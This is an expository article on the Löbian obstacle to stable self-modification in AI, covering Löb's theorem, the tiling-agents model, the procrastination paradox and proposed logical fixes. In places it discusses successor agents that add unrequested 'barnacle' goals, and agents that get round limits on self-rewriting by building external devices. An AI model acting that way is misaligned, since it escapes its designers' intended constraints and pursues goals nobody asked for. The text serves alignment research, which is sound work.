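# Stable self-modification under Löb's theorem

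## The question on Muehlhauser's list and Löb's theorem

Stable self-modification is the problem of how an AI that can change its own program, or build another AI to replace it, could have good reason to expect the new version to pursue the same goals. One natural approach is for the AI to change itself only after proving that the change is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability, so it also limits what such an AI can prove about a successor that reasons the same way.

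Luke Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* (2011–2012), a list of open problems in "Friendly AI" (AI whose goals are good for humanity), contains an early statement of the problem. Muehlhauser worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the heading "Safe AI Architectures" he asks, "How can we develop a reflective decision theory?" A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions, usually by comparing their expected utilities (the average value of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A reflective decision theory would also cover the choice of whether to keep using that rule. Muehlhauser then asks how an agent weighing a "radical modification of its own decision mechanism" can make sure that the change will "keep constant or increase its expected utility".

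Muehlhauser's source for the difficulty is a talk that his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at the 2011 Singularity Summit. He reports Yudkowsky's claim that current decision theories "stumble over Löb's Theorem at this point", and that the field needs a "reflectively consistent" theory, roughly one that an agent using it would not want to replace. The talk was titled "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence", according to the LessWrong thread *official videos from the singularity summit*. According to *AI reflection problem*, another LessWrong post, much of the talk concerned an AI that proves things about its own proofs and uses the results to rewrite itself, without becoming less able to rewrite itself.

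Muehlhauser called his list very preliminary and far from mathematically precise. In his later *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, he wrote that it mapped broad categories without explaining the technical agenda. The post containing the list now opens with a notice that it is "very out-of-date". A reader who asked in the comments whether anyone knew how to avoid Löb's theorem was told "Not yet."

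### Why proof looked attractive

In the same post, Muehlhauser quotes a summary by Daniel Dewey, according to which the reliability of formal proof suggests "long chains of self-improvement are possible". The post therefore presents proof as a reason to hope for stable self-modification, but also, because of Löb's theorem, as the source of the difficulty.

The hope is based on how risks compound. Suppose each self-modification carries an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting the agent's goals. The goals then have about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of surviving 1,000 modifications, and about a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. To give its goals a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 modifications, the agent would need to reduce the risk to about 1 in 100,000 per modification.

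Rates like that are hard to establish by testing. Showing with 95% confidence, by random trials alone, that a component fails in fewer than 1 case in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the cases the component will meet in use. When Yudkowsky introduced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Lobian Obstacle* (2013), his paper with Herreshoff that gave the problem a formal model, he argued on these grounds that statistical testing doesn't suit modifications that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the agent's goals.

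Proof is different because a valid proof from true axioms has a true conclusion. If the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as safe as the first. False axioms could lead to serious errors, but the agent takes that risk only once. With a 1-in-1,000 chance that the axioms are false and no other source of error, the agent has at least a 99.9% chance of getting through 1,000 proved modifications, compared with 37% in the earlier case.

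This claim holds only if the axioms describe the hardware and the goal correctly, since a proof cannot repair a bad description of either. Yudkowsky explicitly disclaimed "absolute safety-feeling". He had in mind only certain kinds of modification at certain stages of development, made inside a computer chip, where the environment is close to deterministic. Even there, the argument works only if the agent has some reason to trust the proofs its successor will produce. Whether it can have such a reason depends on what formal theories can prove about themselves.

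### Theories, proofs and the box

A formal theory consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules of inference for deriving further statements from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure can recognise an axiom and check each use of a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a computer can check whether a given list is a proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof in it gives no reason to believe the statement.

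Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers. It has a few axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

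PA is about numbers, so to express statements about proofs in it, Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every list of formulas a code number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" becomes a statement of arithmetic. The formula □φ, read "box φ", abbreviates the statement that some number codes a proof of φ. It is a sentence in the language of PA, and PA may or may not prove it, whereas PA ⊢ φ is a statement made from outside PA that PA proves φ.

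With the box one can write down what it would mean to trust PA. The soundness schema is the collection of all sentences of the form

□φ → φ

with one sentence for each φ: if φ is provable, then φ. It has to be a collection because no single sentence will do. Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent theory of this kind has no formula in its own language that defines truth for that language, so PA cannot even express "everything PA proves is true" in one line.

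People who use PA believe the schema. Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2020) explains that they are generalising from experience, because every statement PA has proved so far has turned out to be true. Such generalisations are sometimes wrong, whereas PA, as far as anyone knows, proves only true statements. A proof of the schema in PA itself would therefore be more satisfying.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem already rules out a proof of the whole schema. It states that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The consistency of PA is then the sentence ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥". One instance of the soundness schema is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥ because PA refutes ⊥. If PA is consistent, it therefore cannot prove this instance.

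Consistency is also much weaker than soundness. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot refute the new axiom, so the enlarged theory is consistent too. Yet the new axiom is false. An agent reasoning in this theory would never derive a contradiction, but it would hold a false belief about which proofs exist. A parent that knew only that its successor's theory was consistent therefore could not be sure, in general, that the successor's conclusions were true.

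### The theorem and its proof

Gödel's result leaves open which other instances of the schema PA can prove. The answer came out of a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own *provability*. Martin Löb answered him in a 1955 paper, which also contained a more general result that Löb credited to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin himself.

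**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves "if P, then φ" for any P. So PA proves exactly those instances of its soundness schema in which it already proves φ. For example, it proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4" only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. In some of the instances PA cannot prove, φ is true. Goodstein's theorem, which states that every sequence of numbers built by a certain rule eventually reaches 0, is true, but PA cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore cannot prove "if Goodstein's theorem is provable in PA, then it holds", although that sentence is also true.

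The Open Logic Project, an open logic textbook, introduces the proof with a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. In one version, L is the sentence "If L is provable, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that L is provable. Then one can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof of L step by step. Combining the two proofs gives a proof that Santa Claus exists. Whatever has a proof is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if L is provable, then Santa Claus exists. That conditional is L itself, so L has been proved, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

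The step to suspect is "whatever has a proof is true", applied here to the sentence "Santa Claus exists". The other steps can all be carried out in PA, given three facts about the box that logicians call the derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists them:

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. When a proof exists, PA can verify it by calculation.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, one can join them into a proof of B, and PA proves this.
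- **D3.** PA ⊢ □A → □□A. This is D1 carried out inside PA: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The proof also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies the self-reference. For any property of sentences that PA can express, the lemma gives a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

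1. L ↔ (□L → φ). The diagonal lemma provides such an L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). This is the left-to-right half of line 1, boxed by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by the supposition.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
10. □L, from line 9 by D1.
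11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every sentence φ, including the one about Santa Claus, and cause no problem by themselves. Line 7 is the first to use the supposition, and it is the suspect step in the joke.

The answer to Henkin's question follows from Löb's theorem. If PA proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is ⊥. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥ and be inconsistent.

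Conversely, one can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The new theory proves ¬□φ, meaning that PA does not prove φ. PA fails to prove φ exactly when the new theory is consistent, and this equivalence is provable in PA. The new theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Hence PA proves φ.

### What the theorem rules out and what it leaves open

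The argument applies beyond PA to any theory that has mechanically recognisable axioms, contains enough arithmetic, and has a box satisfying the three conditions. An agent therefore can't avoid the argument's conclusion by moving to a richer theory such as set theory.

Redefining the box is more tempting, but J. Barkley Rosser's redefinition is a poor choice for an agent whose whole method is to reason about proofs. It counts φ as provable only when some proof of φ comes before any proof of its negation, in order of code number. If PA is consistent, Rosser's version and the ordinary one count exactly the same sentences as provable, yet PA proves its own "consistency" when Rosser's version is used to express it. But Rosser's version must violate at least one of the derivability conditions, so an agent that adopted it would lose some ordinary piece of reasoning about proofs.

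Another idea is to add the missing instances as axioms. Adding PA's soundness schema to PA gives a stronger theory that proves PA sound. But the box in the new axioms refers to proofs in the old PA, and the stronger theory still doesn't prove the corresponding schema for its own proofs. If the box instead refers to proofs in the enlarged theory itself, that theory satisfies the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for every φ, so it proves every φ, including 0 = 1. *AI reflection problem* describes this failure for an AI given a general rule that whatever it can prove is true.

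Löb's theorem still allows trust in particular proofs. For any specific number n and any φ, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, PA can establish that by calculation, and the conditional holds trivially. So PA proves the conditional for each number individually. But unless PA already proves φ, it cannot prove the single sentence "for every n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is logically equivalent to □φ → φ.

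Commenters on *AI reflection problem* explained what this means for self-modification. An AI can check any single proof that its modified self might produce. But it has to decide whether to modify itself before those proofs exist, so it wants an assurance that covers all of them at once.

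## Why an agent that relies on proof cannot approve an equal successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper reduces the problem to two agents. The parent, A1, decides whether to build a successor, A0. Self-modification is the special case in which A0 replaces A1 on the same hardware. The environment is deterministic and fully known, and the paper first assumes that both agents reason in the same formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA).

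Suppose the task involves two registers, each holding a number. An agent earns $20 if it leaves the registers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, earns nothing if it leaves them untouched, and loses $1,000 if it writes anything else. The answer here is 2 and 6, but the example represents tasks whose answers take far longer to find. An agent that guesses has to be right about 98% of the time to break even, so it makes sense for the agent to write only when it has a proof.

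### From "A0 proved it" to "it is true"

Let G be the statement that the registers end up with sum 8 and product 12, and let Do(b) be the statement that A0 performs the action b. A0 performs b only if it has found a proof in T of Do(b) → G. If b is writing 2 and 6 to the registers, the proof is a line of arithmetic.

A1 doesn't need to know whether A0 will find an answer, because if A0 finds no proof, it leaves the registers alone, which does no harm. A1 only has to show that whatever A0 writes will be correct. The natural argument has three lines.

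1. For every action b, Do(b) → □(Do(b) → G). A1 can establish this by reading A0's program, which writes nothing until its proof checker has accepted a proof.
2. For every action b, □(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G). If T proves that the action achieves the goal, then it does.
3. For every action b, Do(b) → G. This follows from lines 1 and 2.

Line 2 consists of instances of the soundness schema for T. A1 reasons in T, so by Löb's theorem it can prove such an instance only if it can already prove Do(b) → G.

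Suppose b is the action of writing 3 and 5, whose product is 15. T proves Do(b) → ¬G, meaning that this action misses the goal. If T also proved Do(b) → G, it would follow that A0 never writes 3 and 5. So to use line 2 for this action, A1 must already know that A0 won't make this mistake, which is what line 2 was supposed to show.

A1 can prove that *if T is consistent*, A0 will not write 3 and 5. If A0 did write them, T would prove Do(b) → G (by line 1), Do(b) → ¬G (by arithmetic) and Do(b) itself (by retracing A0's computation), which is a contradiction. But T cannot prove its own consistency, so A1 cannot drop the condition.

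In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein pointed out how odd the result is. The designers trust proofs in T, or they would have given the agent a different theory, so why shouldn't the agent trust them too? Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), finds a problem even before the agent changes itself. An agent about to rewrite its code wants to know that it will reason correctly afterwards, but it cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

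The obstacle therefore has little to do with the size of the change. A1 would reject even an exact copy of itself on a faster processor if it had only this argument to go on. This makes A1 too cautious but doesn't corrupt its goals. It doesn't build the successor, and nobody loses $1,000. However, an agent like this cannot improve itself, and designers who want it to must change either its theory or its rule.

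### A chain of weaker and weaker theories

The simplest change is to give the parent a stronger theory than the successor. Let T+1 be T plus, for each property φ, the soundness axiom "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Each axiom covers every n because A1's argument covers all actions at once. An A1 that reasons in T+1 can use line 2 and can therefore approve an A0 that reasons in T.

But A1's own parent needs T+2 to approve A1, since T+2 adds the soundness of T+1. That parent's parent needs T+3, and so on. An agent that starts with T+100 can have a line of 100 successors, each with a weaker theory than its parent. The last one reasons in T and cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T.

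The line of successors is still finite if the first agent uses a theory above every T+n. Let T+ω be the theory that combines T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. An agent reasoning in T+ω can approve a successor that uses any of these theories, but not one that uses T+ω itself. Its successor must therefore use a particular T+n, perhaps with n equal to a trillion, and the line has at most n more steps after that. Starting with T+(ω+1) adds only one generation, because the next agent can use T+ω but then faces the same choice. The labels n, ω and ω+1 are ordinals, and any descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

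An anonymous reviewer for the funder Open Philanthropy thought that something like a very long finite chain of successors would be an easier solution than those MIRI was pursuing. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied for MIRI that finite approaches help "in a sense". He wrote that MIRI wanted to understand why its best models of reasoning cannot handle self-reference, and that nobody was planning to run arithmetical agents and merely refusing to pick a big number. The reviewer seems right that a trillion generations would be plenty for most engineering purposes, but each successor in a long chain can still prove less than its parent.

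The loss includes real mathematics, such as Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot prove. To build a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Next, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it runs 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an astronomically long time, but it also eventually reaches 0.

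For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. PA even proves that it has such a proof for every starting number. But it doesn't prove the general statement that all the sequences reach 0. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) explains how such a gap can arise. A proof of the general statement would use only finitely many of PA's axioms, whereas the proofs for individual numbers may need more and more of them.

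PA+1 closes this gap because it contains the axiom "for every n, if PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0, then it does". A parent reasoning in PA+1 could therefore approve a program that accepts any number, runs its Goodstein sequence and reports when it reaches 0, but a successor reasoning in PA could not prove that the program always finishes. Self-improvement is supposed to produce agents at least as capable as their parents, but this successor can prove less than its parent.

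### Three requirements that together produce the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want self-modifying agents to satisfy three principles, which they call the Vingean, tiling and naturalistic principles. The obstacle arises only when an agent must satisfy all three.

According to the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, a parent should be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and they concluded from this, on good but abstract grounds, that it was trying to win and would be effective. In the formal model, the principle becomes a rule that A1 may refer to A0's actions only in general statements such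 as "for every action b".

Without this principle, the register task is easy. A1 could simulate A0, see that it will write 2 and 6, and check the arithmetic. A1 would then have its own proof of G and would not need line 2. But it would also have done all of A0's work, and a parent that can do that has little reason to build a cleverer successor.

The tiling principle requires agents to approve successors built on the same design and criterion as themselves, as identical tiles repeat across a floor. Most self-modifications should leave most of an agent unchanged, so an agent that can approve only successors with a different theory is a poor model of gradual self-improvement. Without this principle, the shrinking chain is a good solution for as long as it lasts.

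The naturalistic principle treats the agent as part of the world. Rewriting its own code is a physical event like any other, so the agent should judge it by the same standard: does it lead to the goal? If we give internal changes a rule of their own, the obstacle disappears. Call an action *acceptable* under the following two-part definition:

- An external action, such as writing to the registers, is acceptable if it achieves G.
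- An internal action, such as a rewrite of the agent's code, is acceptable if afterwards the agent will perform an action only when T proves that action acceptable.

A1 can check the second condition by reading the new code. It finds that the code runs a proof checker before every action, and it approves the rewrite. It doesn't have to conclude that the new version's proofs are *true*, so it never needs line 2. People outside the system, who believe that T is sound, can see that each version will still write only correct answers.

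The drawback is that someone has to decide which actions are internal and which are external, and there is no natural boundary between them. For example, it is unclear whether plugging in a newly bought processor is an internal change. An agent whose rule forbids some internal change could also build an external device that makes the change for it. The rule for internal changes also ignores their side effects, so the second condition would not rule out a rewrite that happened to overwrite the two registers.

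Merging the two conditions into one makes the problem much worse. Suppose an action is acceptable if it achieves G *or* if T proves it acceptable. This definition, which accidentally recreates Henkin's sentence, lets T prove "if it is provable that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable" for every b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable, including writing 3 and 5.

Weaver suggests a different restriction, under which the second agent only thinks and the first agent acts. For a self-modifying machine, he writes, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers similarly suggested that an agent could improve individual components as long as they keep certain fairly weak properties. Soares answered that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help with this problem. Such a restriction may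 still be sensible engineering, but it prevents the agent from improving the parts it isn't allowed to change.

### Added goals

Even if A1 could use line 2, it would learn only that A0's actions achieve G, not that A0 pursues nothing else. Suppose A0 wants to achieve G and to fill the rest of the disk with digits of π, and acts only on a proof that an action does both. Any such proof also yields a proof that the action achieves G, so A0 passes A1's test.

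Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such additions "barnacles", and they can build up. An A0 with two goals will require its successor to have both, and that successor may add a third. If every agent in a line insists on all of its own goals, goals can be added at each step but not removed. The original goal survives, but the last agent may be doing a great deal that nobody asked for. By A1's standard nothing has gone wrong, because G includes no condition on the disk. A goal that penalized wasted disk space would exclude this barnacle, but not barnacles it didn't penalize.

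Hard-wiring the goal, by allowing A1 to build only successors whose code contains G and no other goal, doesn't repair the problem. A line of code that states G has no effect by itself. The successor's behavior depends on the rest of its program, including the parts that determine what counts as a register. The restriction also covers only things that A1 classes as successors. G gives A1 no reason to care about the restriction for its own sake, so A1 may build any other device that would help with G, whatever else the device does. Hard-wiring is a separate rule for one class of actions, and it has the same weakness as the separate rule for internal changes.

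### Is a proof-based agent a useful model?

Real AI systems do not require a proof before they act, and MIRI's researchers did not expect future ones to. In a 2013 conversation on strategy (Open Philanthropy, 2013), a MIRI speaker guessed that the fastest route to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower algorithms. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his post introducing the paper, Yudkowsky called the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

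Yudkowsky defended the work with a comparison to chess. Someone who cannot describe a perfect player even with unlimited computing power is confused about chess and has no hope of building a player that works within real limits, though someone who can describe one is still a long way from building Deep Blue. He thought self-modification was probably similar, but admitted that he couldn't be certain. On this view, the obstacle is a first difficulty that one can state precisely, and it need not stop anyone from building AI. A commenter defending the work allowed that those who can build such an AI might resolve the problem as a side effect.

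Another commenter objected that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that tunes its own evaluation of positions. If there are something like ten billion comparable models, he argued, work on any one of them is very unlikely to matter, and it would be better to wait until people know what advanced AI looks like. Yudkowsky replied that any formal starting point is progress, because one can then say exactly where it fails. For example, he said, the paper's methods don't carry over to probabilistic agents, since new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion while new axioms never invalidate a proof. His reply is a good reason to start with some formal model, but it gives little reason to choose this one.

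Fallenstein agreed that proof was a "toy model" but had two more specific reasons for studying it. One was that Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Tarski's theorem on truth and Turing's on the halting problem. Similar arguments defeat simple ways of reasoning about probability, so she doubted that the problem would go away once agents became uncertain. The other was that risk compounds over billions of rewrites, so each one calls for extreme confidence, and machine-checked proof was the only way she knew to get it.

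Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested first trying martingales, a tool from probability theory that can bound the chance of failure over very long periods even when every step involves some randomness. When Muehlhauser raised this suggestion with Fallenstein, she accepted that it allows slightly larger risks on some steps. But the agent would still need extreme confidence on most of them, and it couldn't get that confidence from experiments, because nobody can test in advance how an early rewrite will turn out once the AI is vastly more capable.

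Her argument is convincing about the limits of testing but less convincing about proof being the only alternative. Programmers already prove a good deal about particular programs, and an agent could use the same methods to establish line 1, that A0's proof checker works. Line 2 is harder because A0 may build agents that A1 cannot foresee, so A1 has to rely on their reasoning being correct. It doesn't follow that only a proof could justify this reliance. Muehlhauser also objected that formal verification scales badly. Fallenstein answered that future AIs should be much better at it than people, and that they would use it for their own components and not for reasoning about things like chairs.

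In 2016, Open Philanthropy had four internal and eight external reviewers anonymously assess recent MIRI papers. One, reviewing a paper on self-reference in a theorem prover, expected that agents would not have this problem if they reasoned probabilistically and judged their own reliability on the kinds of evidence people use. Another expected future agents to rely on heuristics and to use logic only where it was useful.

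Soares agreed with much of this. He wrote that advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, and that people do manage to trust themselves more or less most of the time. But he argued that if a method wouldn't work, a heuristic that approximates it probably won't work very well either. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. This position is much weaker than the 2013 paper might suggest, and easier to defend. On this view, Löb's theorem is evidence that we lack a theory of self-trust, but it remains open whether that will matter in practice.

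Later work has shown that the difficulty extends beyond theorem provers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model rational agents. Several of them become inconsistent once the agent can form self-referential sentences, because their usual axioms include Löb's three conditions along with some form of self-trust. However, these logics model idealised agents that believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so little can be concluded from the result about a system that learns from data and makes mistakes.

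Proof has become a more realistic tool for self-modifying programs than it was in 2013. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which can change its own rules while running. A person or a language model can propose a change but must supply a proof that existing programs will behave as before, and a small trusted checker verifies the proof. The system accepted a rule that lets a number act as multiplication by that number, and rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result. The criteria for accepting changes can also be changed, but only with approval from one level up, so no level has to approve its own replacement. The whole system depends on a proof checker that people trust from outside it.

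## Logical systems that allow an endless chain of successors

A chain of agents using the theories T+n ends because each successor must use a theory with a smaller n, until the chain reaches T. Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2013 paper, found an infinite sequence of theories T(0), T(1), T(2), ... in which each theory proves that the next one is sound. An agent reasoning in T(0) can therefore approve a successor reasoning in T(1), which can approve one reasoning in T(2), and so on without end.

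### Herreshoff's descending theories

The theory T(n) consists of PA and, for every property φ, this axiom:

*If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if T(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).*

ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics that is much stronger than PA. If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the condition holds for every n, and PA can confirm it for any particular n by calculation. So T(n) can trust T(n+1) unconditionally. The definition still needs the condition, because without it Löb's theorem would make every theory in the sequence inconsistent.

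To see why the theories are consistent, suppose first that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The condition in T(n) is then false, so T(n) proves no more than PA. T(n−1) is PA plus the soundness of PA, which is called PA+1. T(n−2) is PA+2, and so on up to T(0), which is PA+n. ZF proves that all of these are consistent. Since ZF can carry out this argument, it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent", and therefore "if T(0) is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

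Suppose T(0) were inconsistent. ZF could verify the contradiction and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T(0) is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because T(0) proves everything they prove.

Agents in this chain can approve their successors for any goal, and they keep more mathematical strength than PA. Every theory in the sequence contains PA+1, so every theory proves PA+1 sound and contains PA+2, and so on. All the agents can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem. The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* describes the result as a kind of illusion of self-trust, in which no theory trusts itself but each trusts another that looks just like it.

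The drawback is that every T(n) proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let F be the statement "some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF", and let A be "every T(n) proves F". Suppose PA proves A. Then T(n) proves that T(n+1) proves F, which lets T(n) prove F by cases. If ZF is consistent, everything T(n+1) proves is true, so F is true. If ZF is inconsistent, F is true by definition. This works for every n, so A holds. The argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves A, then A", and by Löb's theorem PA proves A.

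Each agent can thus show that any particular number does not code a contradiction in ZF, yet it believes that some number does. This belief about set theory is false, and the same defect also affects the agent's practical decisions.

### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave that to its successor.

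Suppose the agents in Herreshoff's chain have the goal that one of them presses a button. Agent n presses it unless it finds a proof in T(n) that some later agent will. Agent n can reason as follows. Agent n+1 either presses the button or has found a proof in T(n+1) that a later agent will. T(n+1) is sound, so if there is such a proof, a later agent will press the button. Either way, agent n doesn't need to press it. Every agent reasons this way, so none of them presses the button.

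Each agent has therefore proved something false. The same argument applies beyond ZF and Herreshoff's particular condition, to any sequence of theories that a computer can generate, provided each theory proves the next one sound for all statements. No such sequence can consist of sound theories, so a repair has to weaken what each theory proves about the next one's soundness.

An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory (ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice) avoids this procrastination. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an untrusted component suggests an action and supplies a proof that it is at least as good as a fixed fallback action, here pressing the button. If the proof fails, the agent takes the fallback. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call the obstacle "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination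 paradox", though it also prevents good rewrites.

They find a further problem in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. If the machine carries on unchanged, it keeps relying on its proof checker, and it can't prove that the theory behind the checker is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the checker might accept a bogus proof for any policy, including the best one. The machine can't rule out that it would adopt the best policy this way, so it can't prove that any rewrite would be strictly better.

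### Trusting only some conclusions

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano worked out a safer version of Herreshoff's sequence. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* keeps the condition on n and replaces ZF with ZFC, but T(n) adds only that T(n+1) is consistent. Almost the same argument as before shows that all the theories are consistent, so their added axioms are true and the theories are also sound.

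Consistency is enough for goals of the form "for every time t, some checkable condition holds at t", which logicians call Π1 statements. "The world is never destroyed" is one, if a computer could in principle work out what happens up to any given time. If such a statement is false, it fails at some time t, and PA can prove this by calculation. A theory that contains PA and proves the false statement would therefore be inconsistent. So if T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent, it also proves that any Π1 statement provable in T(n+1) is true.

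"Some agent eventually presses the button" does not have this form, because no finite period of waiting refutes it. The parent therefore has no general reason to believe its successor's proof of it, and the paradox doesn't arise. "Some agent presses the button by noon" has the right form, but trusting a proof of it is harmless because an agent still waiting at the last moment can't prove that another delay would be fine.

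This version loses some mathematical strength. T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent, which T(n+1) can't prove itself, so each agent can prove slightly less than its parent. However, logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and this ordinal can fall only finitely many times along the chain. Fallenstein conjectured that it always equals PA's. Unlike the agents in Herreshoff's chain, these agents can't prove Goodstein's theorem, because it doesn't follow from PA plus true consistency statements.

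Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that compare expected utilities, provided that later rewards count for less and the total possible reward is finite. Events after some distant step can then change the total only slightly. The claim that a rewrite is at least as good as the fallback becomes a series of checks, one for each finite horizon, which is the form the method requires. A designer who wants something to happen eventually, however late, has to settle for a deadline or a discount.

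### An unspecified number of steps

The 2013 paper also contains a system of Fallenstein's, called parametric polymorphism, in which parent and successor use exactly the same theory. The theory Tκ is PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the theory never specifies. For every statement φ it has the axiom:

*If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.*

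Induction shows that every theorem of Tκ is true, whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because their condition is false, and the rest of the theory is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose that every theorem is true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms state that every theorem is true for n, which we have supposed. So the axioms and everything that follows from them are true for n + 1.

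Löb's theorem causes no problem because the theory's trust is conditional. When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". But Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0, since its theorems must also hold when κ is 0.

An agent that acts only when Tκ proves that its action keeps the world safe for the next κ steps can approve a successor with the same theory and rule. If κ is 0, the agent has nothing to prove. Otherwise, the axiom implies that the successor's action will keep the world safe for κ − 1 steps, and the agent checks that its own step is safe, which makes κ steps in all. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and no agent in the chain is weaker than its parent.

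The agent's theorem holds for every value of κ, so its designers can conclude that the world is safe forever. The agent can't conclude this, because it believes that κ is some definite finite number. No experiment could reveal that number, since nothing in the world corresponds to it. As far as the agent can tell, after κ steps one of its descendants may reason in an inconsistent theory and do anything. This doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because its goal covers only κ steps. Its successor treats its own κ the same way.

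The system avoids the procrastination paradox. To justify waiting, the agent would need a proof that works even when κ is 0, and in that case it has no reason to trust its successor. It has no such proof, so it presses the button. The drawback, as with the consistency version of Herreshoff's theories, is that the designers have to state their goals step by step, up to a limit.

### Replacing κ with large cardinals

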